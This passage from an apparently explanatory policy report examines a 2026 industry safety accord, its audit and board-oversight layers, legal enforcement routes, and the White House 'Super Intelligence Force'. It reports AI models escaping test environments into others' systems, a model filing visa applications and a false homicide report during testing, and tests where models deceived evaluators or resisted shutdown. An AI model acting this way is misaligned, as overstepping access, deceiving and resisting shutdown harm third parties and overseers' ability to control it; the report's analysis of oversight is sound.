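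The Accord set no deadlines for the layers, but the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with the Force on 3 December. They would announce by 31 December how they planned to put the controls in place, and have "minimum internal standards" for them by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. Their roadmaps on cybersecurity and biosecurity were also due by 31 December, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, in which case there could be six different minimums.

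### The internal team

A separate team inside each company checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that problems get fixed. The companies agreed in December to form these teams by the end of the year.

The Accord requires a company to "empower" this team but lists no powers. The team might be able to delay a launch, or it might only be able to request a delay. According to the reports about OpenAI, employees noticed the problem and raised it, but executives overruled them. Another team that executives could overrule would not have helped much.

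A way for warnings to reach the board without going through executives might have helped. The Accord provides one, since the board committee receives reports from both the internal auditors and the staff who run the controls. Directors would then at least know about a warning before the incident, provided no executive rewrote the report first.

### The outside auditor

The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and reports to the board committee.

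Each company decides what its own controls are intended to do, though, so one that sets modest controls and follows them could pass an audit that a more ambitious company would fail. This kind of audit can show that a company does what it promised, but not that the promise was good enough or that the model is safe.

The wording lets a company choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", and that choice matters for the same reason. An auditor usually examines records and procedures, while an evaluator such as METR tests the model itself and might find a dangerous ability that the company's controls had missed. A company that wanted an easy review would presumably choose an auditor.

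Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the Accord names no auditors. Each company can pick its own, and the Accord has no rule on who pays, how much access the auditor gets or whether anyone publishes the findings. Under the accounting rules, by contrast, the board's audit committee, not management, hires the auditor, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and a federal oversight board inspects the audit firms. Congress added these protections because Enron's auditor had earned large fees from Enron.

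The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, but no date is set for finishing an audit, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract that day, then wait a year for the first report.

### The board committee

An independent committee of each company's board of directors oversees all of this. It hears from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor, and has to make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The six companies "will aim to" have these committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord, a hedge that the other December commitments don't have.

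No layer has explicit power to halt a release, but this committee is the most likely to stop one, because a board can tell a chief executive to wait. How often it would do so depends on how independent its members are. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power, so he can replace directors who displease him. Directors also have a duty to the company and its shareholders, and a delay may harm them even if it benefits the public.

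The Accord does not require the committee to pass its findings to CAISI, to other developers or to the people whose systems a model has entered. The Force has since asked the companies for incident reports, which they did not promise on 29 September.

### Regular meetings and later laws

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. These meetings could clear up some of the Accord's vague terms. If the six agreed on what "robust" means, an auditor could measure them all against the same standard. But the Accord doesn't specify how often they should meet or what happens when they disagree, and it doesn't include smaller developers or the government in the meetings.

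Antitrust law may also limit what the companies discuss. Rivals can usually agree on safety standards without much legal risk. But an agreement to slow down, which is what Amodei wanted, could look like a plan to restrict competition, and the Accord offers no exemption. This makes the pace of development the hardest subject for the companies to discuss at these meetings.

Near the end, the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and say they are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them. The remark about laws binds nobody, but it has some value as an admission because Trump, who has resisted new AI rules, signed a document that treats them as a reasonable possibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the remark vague but reads it as leaving open a tougher federal regime.

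Congress is unlikely to use that opening soon. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI recommendations obsolete. If Congress did write the four layers into law, it would have to decide what the Accord leaves open, starting with who picks the auditor.

### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding", which implies that it isn't legally binding. Duball found no enforcement mechanism. A court probably wouldn't treat the Accord as a contract, because nobody presented it as one and the government promised the companies nothing in return.

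A moral obligation can still change a company's behaviour if other people can see whether the company meets it and care when it doesn't. Customers, employees and rivals may all care whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but it is harder for them to see whether it does. The audits can stay private, so a company could neglect its controls for months before anyone outside noticed, and the first sign might be another incident.

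A company that ignored a pledge that Trump signed might also reasonably worry about getting a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The Accord contains no such threat, and the pressure would last only as long as Trump's interest in the subject, but for now it may give companies more reason to keep the pledge than the word "morally" does.

### Whether a broken promise could reach a court

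Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely both to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and to affect their choices.

The FTC has used this power to police voluntary schemes before. It brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for moving personal data from Europe to the United States.

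The Accord is a harder case because it mostly makes promises about the future. A company that sincerely promises an audit and then fails to arrange one has broken its word, but it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC would have a much better case if the company later told customers that an outside auditor was checking its models when none was. The December dates make a broken promise easier to identify, because whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December is a question of fact, whereas lawyers could dispute for years whether its controls are "robust".

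Even if the FTC won a case, the company might face little penalty at first. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order and fines the company if it breaks the order. Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy.

The FTC also probably wouldn't want to bring the case. When asked about misuse of frontier models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The commissioners he has kept would have to sue over an accord that he signed and is proud of.

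On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord, Governor Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false claim about the Accord's controls could therefore break California law regardless of what the FTC does. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the Act will affect AI governance around the world. As passed, the Act doesn't require an outside audit, so on that point the companies volunteered for more than it requires.

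Investors could sue as well, since Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded and Anthropic has been preparing to go public. They would have trouble suing over the Accord's general language, much of which reads like a corporate ethics code. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over the chief executive's violation of the company's published ethics code, because the court regarded such codes as aspirations.

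People whose systems a model enters can rely on ordinary law, with or without the Accord. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated a California law on computer access and fraud, and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. The Accord might help plaintiffs in future cases, because a court deciding whether a company was careless can consider what precautions the industry itself regards as proper. Six companies have now signed a list of precautions that they call "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", and skipping one could count against a company in court.

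### The argument over self-policing

Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the President's leadership. Basu took this as a claim that the work was finished. Trump compared the document to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

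Sacks has a point, because each company has now publicly stated its obligations to everyone else, and a chief executive can't easily claim later that safety was somebody else's job. But accepting responsibility usually includes accepting the consequences of failure, and the Accord sets none. Amodei's description fits better, and later events support it. In December the companies added dates that the Accord had lacked, though this took them two months.

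Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." A developer's own staff do know a model best, but CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups were already examining these models, and the Accord itself has outsiders check the controls. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. If that is right, complexity is a reason to hire good inspectors, who could work for a regulator as easily as for the company.

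Huang made the commercial argument that "safety is how trust is earned." A company whose models misbehave will lose customers, so it has its own reasons to be careful. This probably works quite well for faults that customers can see. It works less well for the incidents that led to the Accord, because the organisations whose systems the models entered may have had no business with the developer to withdraw. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the American people bear the costs of the developers' unsafe decisions. He wants regulation and "robust legal liability", which would move those costs back to the companies.

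Pascal also blames the race between developers. A company that spends an extra month on safety may lose that month to a rival, even if both would prefer to be careful. The best reply is that the Accord binds six rivals to the same steps, so none of them has to be careful alone. Huang described the developers as "moving together as one". But this only works if each company believes the others are complying, which it cannot check because the audits are private. The Accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer.

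Supporters of the administration's approach would rather accept these gaps than have the government fill them. At the White House that day, Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but acknowledges that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard in weeks, whereas Congress might take years to pass a law, and the models could have changed by then.

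That flexibility is an advantage while nobody knows what good controls look like. It is a weaker reason to keep audit results secret, since a company can publish an audit without a regulator telling it how to build a model. The companies' record supports both sides. They disclosed the summer's incidents, which a purely self-interested industry might have tried to hide, but outsiders learned of the warnings inside OpenAI only because somebody showed its emails to a newspaper.

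## The creation of the Super Intelligence Force: its leaders and their powers

According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), Trump told the news site Axios on 1 October 2026, two days after the companies signed the Accord, that he would name an "AI czar" within three or four days. The term has no legal meaning, but Washington uses it for whichever official coordinates AI policy across the government. Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who described it and a new task force to *The Wall Street Journal* on 3 October. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social the next day.

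### The announcement

Trump wrote that the Force is "tasked with coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in Super Intelligence, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It must also protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. Clayton gave the *Journal* the same two aims in a statement carried by Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Almost any AI policy could serve these aims, from testing models to building power stations.

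Trump also listed the groups the Force will deal with: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. He did not list foreign governments. Infrastructure providers have an obvious interest because an AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down the systems they run, such as power grids and water systems.

Reports differ on what the Force will do with these groups. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it will "reach out" to them, while Stan says it will coordinate all the government's dealings with them. That coordinating role could overlap with the work of CAISI, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made industry's main contact for testing models.

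The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. This makes sense because its members are senior officials from different departments, and only the President, or someone who speaks for him, can settle disputes between them. But Wiles is also a member, so the group reports in part to one of its own members.

*Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (Reuters, 2026) gives the fullest list of members, citing the *Journal*. Clayton leads the Force, with Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor as vice chairs. The other members include Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Ruberry puts Clayton and Ferguson jointly in charge, but the *Journal* had interviewed Clayton and seen the Force's charter, so its version is probably right.

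### Jay Clayton

During Trump's first term, Clayton, a lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. In 2025 he became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, whose office handles many terrorism and spying cases. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence director in July 2026, about two months before Trump gave him a second job.

Clayton's time at the SEC may turn out to be the more useful preparation. In 2018, under his leadership, the SEC issued guidance on when listed companies should tell investors about cyberattacks. The Force has to examine a similar question about how AI companies report breaches and other incidents to the government.

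Clayton has called AI a national security issue and said that "the risk of not being first is high". He also rejected the slowdown that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September to give developers more time to evaluate new models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed the idea, but Clayton told CNBC, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy" (quoted in Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

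His argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States may lose its lead without making anyone safer. An agreement with China could remove that objection, but Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Reuters. Clayton had therefore ruled out one answer to the risks of AI before the Force began to study them.

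As intelligence director, Clayton has little power over AI companies. Congress created the post in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly to make the intelligence agencies share what they knew. The director advises the President, sets priorities for what the agencies collect and analyse, and puts together their budget. Clayton can ask the agencies to find out what Chinese developers are building, but he can't order an American company to hand over a model or delay a release.

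A 2018 law on supply chain security does give the director one power over suppliers, which is to bar a company's products from the intelligence agencies' systems. Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, used it in 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss software company. An AI developer under such an order would lose some government customers but could keep selling to everyone else.

Trump had also spent the summer shrinking Clayton's office. In June he asked the acting director, Bill Pulte, to carry out an "immediate and needed downsizing" and send staff back to their home agencies, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump says he is seeking permanent US intelligence chief with security experience*. Defense One (2026) reported that about 50 career and political staff had lost their roles there by July. In the Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's plan to tear down ODNI*, a former senior White House official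 said the office "doesn't have any real power".

That official was unkind, but the office does depend on other agencies for most of its information and nearly all of its technical work. Trump probably gave Clayton the job more because he trusts him than because the office was suited to it.

### Andrew Ferguson

Ferguson has more useful legal powers over AI companies than the other three leaders. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive conduct and enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. The FTC can also demand documents and sworn answers before it has decided whether anyone broke the law. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

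Ferguson used to be wary of applying these powers to AI. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. He objected to treating a tool as illegal just because someone might use it for fraud. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, when he was chairman.

By the time Trump named him to the Force, however, Ferguson had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing non-profit METR over the agents that escaped their test environments. Stan expected the formal demands within weeks. The investigation is consistent with Ferguson's view in the Rytr case, where the worry was about what customers might do with a tool. In the escapes, the developers were running the models themselves when the models entered other people's systems.

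The investigation could uncover things the companies would never volunteer, such as internal warnings. But Ferguson can't simply pass them to the rest of the Force. The law requires the FTC to keep documents it obtains by compulsion confidential. There are exceptions for Congress and law enforcement agencies, but a White House task force doesn't clearly fit either one.

His two roles also conflict, because the Force needs OpenAI and Anthropic to cooperate voluntarily, while the FTC may sue them. A company might tell the Force less because one of the Force's vice chairs is investigating it, or it might cooperate eagerly in the hope of gentler treatment. METR is in an awkward position too. It is one of the few organisations with experience as an outside evaluator, and the companies that signed the Accord have made a non-binding pledge to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. The FTC generally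 can't sue a genuine non-profit for unfair or deceptive conduct, but it can demand documents from one, and answering would take up a small organisation's time.

### Emil Michael

Michael is Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He was previously a senior executive at Uber. In December 2025, when the Pentagon gave its staff a new platform for commercial AI models, he said there was "no prize for second place" in the race for AI dominance. Clayton expressed much the same view in his remark about the risk of not being first.

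Michael influences AI companies mostly through the Pentagon's role as a customer. He oversees its research priorities and its main AI office, which in 2025 awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon can write testing requirements into such contracts. It can also exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if it sees a security risk, though officials above or alongside Michael, including Hegseth, make that decision.

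None of this lets Michael stop a company from releasing a model to the public. His department wants to use the most capable models as soon as it can, so he has a reason to favour shorter testing in the Force's discussions.

### Scott Kupor

Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for most of the federal civil service. He was previously managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

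Kupor has some authority over the government's own use of AI but none over AI companies. A 2020 law required OPM to identify the skills needed for federal AI jobs and to create or update a job category for those jobs. OPM can also let agencies skip some of the usual hiring steps when they can't find enough qualified people. In December 2025 he launched the US Tech Force, a programme to bring about 1,000 technologists, many of them early in their careers, into government for two-year terms.

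That makes Kupor a more sensible choice than he first appears. People who can test frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them than in government, so a government that wants to test more models has to find ways to recruit testers. Kupor can speed up their hiring, though he can do little to raise their pay.

### Vance, Bessent and Hegseth

Vance outranks everyone else on the Force, including Clayton, but his office gives him no powers over AI companies. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he told other governments that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future.

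Bessent has more practical authority. The June order made the Treasury one of the agencies responsible for setting up the classified testing process and the early access scheme. He also chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks, and his department can impose sanctions. These powers would help against a foreign investor or a hostile buyer but are a poor way to correct a fault in an American company's model.

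Hegseth's department includes the NSA, which also has a role under the June order. Two of the Force's members therefore run departments that already have a formal role in testing AI, but only for its cyber abilities.

### Sacks, Kratsios and the Commerce Department

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's first AI czar until March 2026. He will advise the Force from outside government, as will Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Advisers who aren't government employees generally aren't covered by the criminal law that bars officials from working on matters affecting their own investments. This makes it easier to use a working investor's expertise, but it also increases the risk that his investments will influence his advice.

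The reported lists don't include Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, even though he had just been asked, in the renaming order, to draft the legal definition of "super intelligence". He had also argued at the UN Security Council against new international structures. His office normally coordinates technology policy across departments, so the Force has taken over at least some of that work.

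Lutnick is also missing, although he attended the White House lunch with the companies on 29 September. His absence matters more for testing because his Commerce Department contains CAISI, which has the agreements with developers and the staff who examine their models. The department also controls exports, and officials apparently used that power in June to take Claude Fable 5 off the market. If the lists are complete, the Force has no member from the department that does the most varied testing and has made the strongest intervention so far.

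Clayton can still ask Commerce for help, and Lutnick would be unwise to refuse a group that reports to the President. But CAISI would then be carrying out decisions that its own department did not help make.

### An intelligence chief in charge

*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. An intelligence director can do part of this job very well. His agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal a model or use one in an attack, and he can share those secrets with the other members, which a science adviser might find harder.

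Clayton is less well placed to learn what American companies are doing, although the incidents of summer 2026 happened inside such companies. An executive order from 1981 limits how intelligence agencies collect information about "United States persons", which include most companies incorporated in the country. There are good reasons to keep these limits, which protect Americans from spying by their own government, but they also mean that Clayton depends on what developers choose to tell him, or on agencies such as CAISI that work with developers openly.

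His position could make the Force more secretive. A 1972 law generally requires groups that advise the President to hold open meetings if they have members from outside government. The intelligence director can exempt groups that his office uses if he finds that national security requires it. The Force may not need an exemption. In 2005 a federal appeals court let Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force keep its records private because outsiders had no vote or veto in it, and Sacks and Rice, as advisers, may have no vote or veto in the Force.

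Some secrecy is sensible, since nobody should publish instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. But consumer and religious groups may not want to confide in the country's top intelligence official, and they will have trouble judging whether he listened if the discussions stay private.

Cooperation with allies could also become more uneven. The United States shares its most sensitive intelligence mainly with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the Force relied on those channels to share what it learns about models, Britain and Canada would receive the information, but the other four G7 allies, including France, would not.

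### A task force created by a post

A president can tell his own officials to work together in a letter, in a meeting or on social media, so Trump didn't need a law or an executive order to form the group. But the post leaves out details that an order would normally include. The June order, for example, named the agencies responsible for each task, set deadlines and listed the legal limits. No comparable document sets out what agencies outside the Force must do for it.

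In July 2017 Trump announced on Twitter that transgender people could no longer serve in the armed forces. The next day the country's top general, Joseph Dunford, told commanders that nothing would change until the Defense Secretary had received the President's direction and issued guidance. The Force is a simpler case, because its members can start meeting without anyone else's permission. An agency that receives an unwelcome request from the Force could still reasonably ask to see something in writing.

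The federal government also publishes executive orders in an official journal, so anyone can check what they require. The Force has a charter, but the public first learned of its contents from a newspaper. Since Trump created the Force with a post, he can change its members or abolish it the same way.

### First reactions

Stan was the harshest early critic, saying the Force had "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government". The claim that it has no place in government goes too far, since its members are senior officials who report to the President. But the lack of statutory authority is important, because the Force can only use powers that its members or other agencies already have. Stan also contrasts the Force with Europe's approach. In May the European Union ratified a Council of Europe treaty on AI, which gives governments legal duties that no post can remove, although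 ratifying a treaty doesn't get any models tested either.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, was more hopeful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published three days after the announcement. He thinks the United States should lead in finding new AI threats, especially from adversaries, while resisting overregulation. He also expects the Force to let the industry take the lead on safety. In September he had argued in the Council's *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments were only a start and that real safety would need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

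The first problem he wants the Force to deal with is who sets the safety standards. He argues that nobody will trust the six companies if they define safety, choose what to measure and then judge themselves. If left alone, he expects, they would look at whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. National security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would ask whether it leaks personal information.

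Nguyen proposes a "national security bridge" between the government and the companies. A national laboratory or federally funded research centre with experience of testing frontier AI would help decide what to measure. He suggests Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Civil society groups would nominate an organisation of their own to raise the harms that worry them most, such as dangers to children.

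The TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chairs, already does some of this by bringing national laboratories and the NSA into model testing. Nguyen's bridge would add an earlier step, in which the government helps choose the standards companies test against. That could prevent a repeat of June's disagreement between Anthropic and Commerce over how serious a jailbreak had to be. Giving CAISI this job would be simpler than creating another intermediary, but somebody on the Force would have to argue for CAISI.

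A later proposal, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), starts from the possibility that standards fail. Wasinger and Yang see little chance of settling the argument between safety and innovation while the United States is competing with China. They point to controlled tests in which models tried to deceive evaluators or resist shutdown. A last-resort defense would be worth having, but testing would still be necessary because the government would have to know that a model was dangerous before using the defense.

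Nguyen's second priority is getting the public and US allies to see whatever the Force and the companies build as legitimate. He wants a forum set up quickly where allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute can take part and comment on the standards. This would give allies a say in how American companies test their models, though Nguyen doesn't propose giving them a vote.

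## The Force's charter, first meeting and work so far

The Force had its first case before it formally adopted a charter. Anthropic told the government that one of its models had applied for visas on the State Department's website during testing, and on 9 October 2026 the Force's leaders responded by warning the whole industry.

### The visa applications

In May, the model submitted one application for a nonimmigrant visa, the kind tourists and students need, and in August it submitted another 19. It also sent Philadelphia authorities a made-up homicide report, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department hadn't processed any of the applications when they came to light. The incident prompted the Force's first "action", Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

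The action was a statement, described most fully in AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. It said that a developer that learns of a safety incident should tell the authorities without delay, limit the damage and work with the organisations whose systems the model reached. The leaders told Anthropic in particular to be completely open with the public and to remedy any harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes their warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

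Anthropic had already done some of this. According to AiSeek, Anthropic discovered the activity in late September and reported it to the government itself. On the evening of 9 October, it issued a review that acknowledged several similar incidents but didn't name every organisation affected.

The Force needs companies to come forward like this, and a public scolding may make the next company hesitate. But officials had some reason to be annoyed, because the May application apparently went unnoticed for about four months, and by then the model had submitted 19 more. A duty to report immediately doesn't help when nobody has noticed the incident. Better monitoring during tests might help, and Anthropic has since revised how it runs its evaluations.

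### The charter and the 120 days

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on Thursday 15 October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The charter does not appear to be public. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the White House's summary of the meeting and Clayton and Kupor's comments to reporters.

The summary described in Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) established the group for 120 days. That period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from the meeting. It would end on 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement on 4 October, but Gold ties the start to the adoption of the charter.

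By then the Force is supposed to have recommendations for the President. Curi (2026) interviewed Kupor shortly after the announcement for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Kupor suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, though it was too early to know. He argued that a law based on "a static set of knowledge" could have unintended consequences, and he didn't want the Force to produce a "Ph.D. dissertation".

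Three committees divide the work. Michael leads one on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a separate working group on carrying out the Accord. The Labor Department is to receive reports on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Little is known about other agencies' duties under the charter.

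Judging by their titles, none of these groups is responsible for testing models before release. The Commerce Department still does that. According to Curi, the department's voluntary reviews had already covered top models from Anthropic and OpenAI and had recently expanded to Google.

The Force also agreed to commission a report on the risks of AI from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, whose members are mostly from outside government. The report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications; and "model control and accountability". The third presumably means how developers keep a model within its limits and who is responsible when they fail. It also covers the summer's escapes from test environments.

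Clayton said that David Sacks, a co-chair of the council, would lead the study. Trump appointed Zuckerberg and Huang to the council in March 2026, so two executives who signed the Accord may help to assess the risks of their own companies' products. They know the technology well, but readers will have reason to ask who drafted the part on accountability. The council is covered by the 1972 law on open meetings, so its report is more likely to become public than the Force's papers.

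Curi describes a split inside the administration over how much oversight AI needs. Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow developers down or reduce competition. The Force has given its risk study and incident-reporting system to Sacks and Michael, who are among the officials and advisers most sceptical of regulation. Companies may find it easier to accept a reporting system that Michael designs, but he has less reason than Bessent to make it demanding.

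Reuters lists the duties that came out of the first meeting but not who attended. On CNBC the next day, Clayton called the meeting "very good" and said it had set out a path for putting the Accord into practice. The officials did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan cites.

### What companies have to report

Michael's committee has to develop a procedure for meeting the demand of 9 October. Reuters reports that his task includes reviewing and developing ways for companies to give the government early warnings and regular notice of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues".

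The visa applications that prompted the demand would count only as one of the "other issues" on that list, because the incident wasn't clearly a breach, a hack or a jailbreak. The model filled in a public web form, and State Department officials said that nobody had broken into the department's network. There is also no sign that a user had got round the model's safeguards.

People find narrow jailbreaks all the time, and a company that reported each one would bury the government in trivial notices. If companies report only the serious ones, somebody has to decide what "serious" means. Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about that in June. Anthropic then began drafting a severity standard with other companies, and that standard could help define the term.

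The demand is also vague about who should receive a report. AiSeek refers only to federal agencies and "authorities". A developer could reasonably choose CAISI, which knows the models, or CISA, which handles cyberattacks on infrastructure, or the FBI, or the Force itself. In an emergency, the developer would waste time working out whom to tell, and the agency it chose might not pass the warning on.

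The Force asks companies to report incidents "without delay" but sets no deadline. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, mostly as events that hurt people or show a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Twenty unprocessed visa applications almost certainly wouldn't qualify. The Force therefore asks for reports of many more incidents than California does, but California can penalize companies that don't report.

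Clayton told CNBC that the federal government would deal with any wrongdoing by such a company through the FTC or the Justice Department. AiSeek calls the new reporting requirement mandatory but concedes that the administration hasn't specified any penalties.

### What the Force can do without Congress

No statute created the Force, so its leaders can only ask a company for information. A company may well comply because it wants good relations with the government. To compel anyone, the Force's leaders need an agency that already has the power.

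The President can't make a request mandatory just by declaring it so. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Requiring every AI developer to report incidents would also need a legal basis.

| Step | Who could take it | Main limit |
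|---|---|---|
| Ask for an incident report | The Force | The company can refuse |
| Demand documents and sworn answers | The FTC | The demand has to serve an FTC investigation |
| Prosecute over a model that entered someone's computer | The Justice Department | Prosecutors usually have to prove intent |
| Make testing a condition of a federal contract | The Pentagon and other agencies that buy AI | A company can turn down the contract |
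| Cut off foreign users of a model | The Commerce Department | Export law is about foreign access, not use by Americans |
| Make every developer report incidents | Probably only Congress | An older defence law might support a partial version |
| Require approval before every release | Congress | The June order disclaims any such requirement |
| Fine a company for missing an Accord deadline | Congress | The Accord is voluntary |

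The Justice Department's powers are weaker than they look, because when a model hacks a computer or lies on a visa application during a test, prosecutors have to find a person who intended it. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and lying on a visa application is a crime if the applicant does it knowingly. An engineer who gave a model too much internet access may have been careless, but carelessness generally isn't enough under these laws. The FTC is the more useful of the two agencies Clayton named, because it doesn't have to prove intent to show that a practice is unfair.

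The Commerce Department could act against a model as quickly as it did in June, but it isn't among the Force's reported members. Clayton would therefore have to persuade Commerce Secretary Lutnick or go through the President.

The older defence law in the table is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents some control over industry for national security. In 2023 President Biden used it to tell developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. He could try using the Act in the same way to make developers report incidents, as long as Congress keeps renewing it, but many Republicans attacked Biden's use of the Act as a misuse of the law.

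Kupor and other officials have more faith in investors. Curi reports that they believe outside audits and direct reporting to boards have severe implications under securities law, rivaling those of traditional oversight. If an auditor tells a board that the company's controls don't work and the company then assures investors that they do, shareholders could sue over the false statement, and the auditor's report would be strong evidence. They could also sue directors who ignore the report. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the board's failure to monitor aircraft safety.

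This threat is real, but it protects shareholders, who care about a safety failure mainly when it costs the company money. The visa applications probably cost Anthropic very little. A lawsuit also comes after the damage is done, and a company can avoid false statements by saying nothing about its controls.

### An industry regulator like FINRA

Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He knows the model well from chairing the SEC, where he oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms.

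A 1938 law allows brokers to police themselves under the SEC's supervision. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA and pay fees, which help pay for the inspectors. FINRA writes rules, sets exams for brokers and examines firms' records. It can fine or expel a member. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, can overturn its punishments and can discipline FINRA for failing to do its job.

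If a broker hides a customer's losses and a FINRA examiner asks for the records, refusing to provide them is itself an offence that can end the broker's career. A panel then hears the case. If it bars the broker from the industry, the broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

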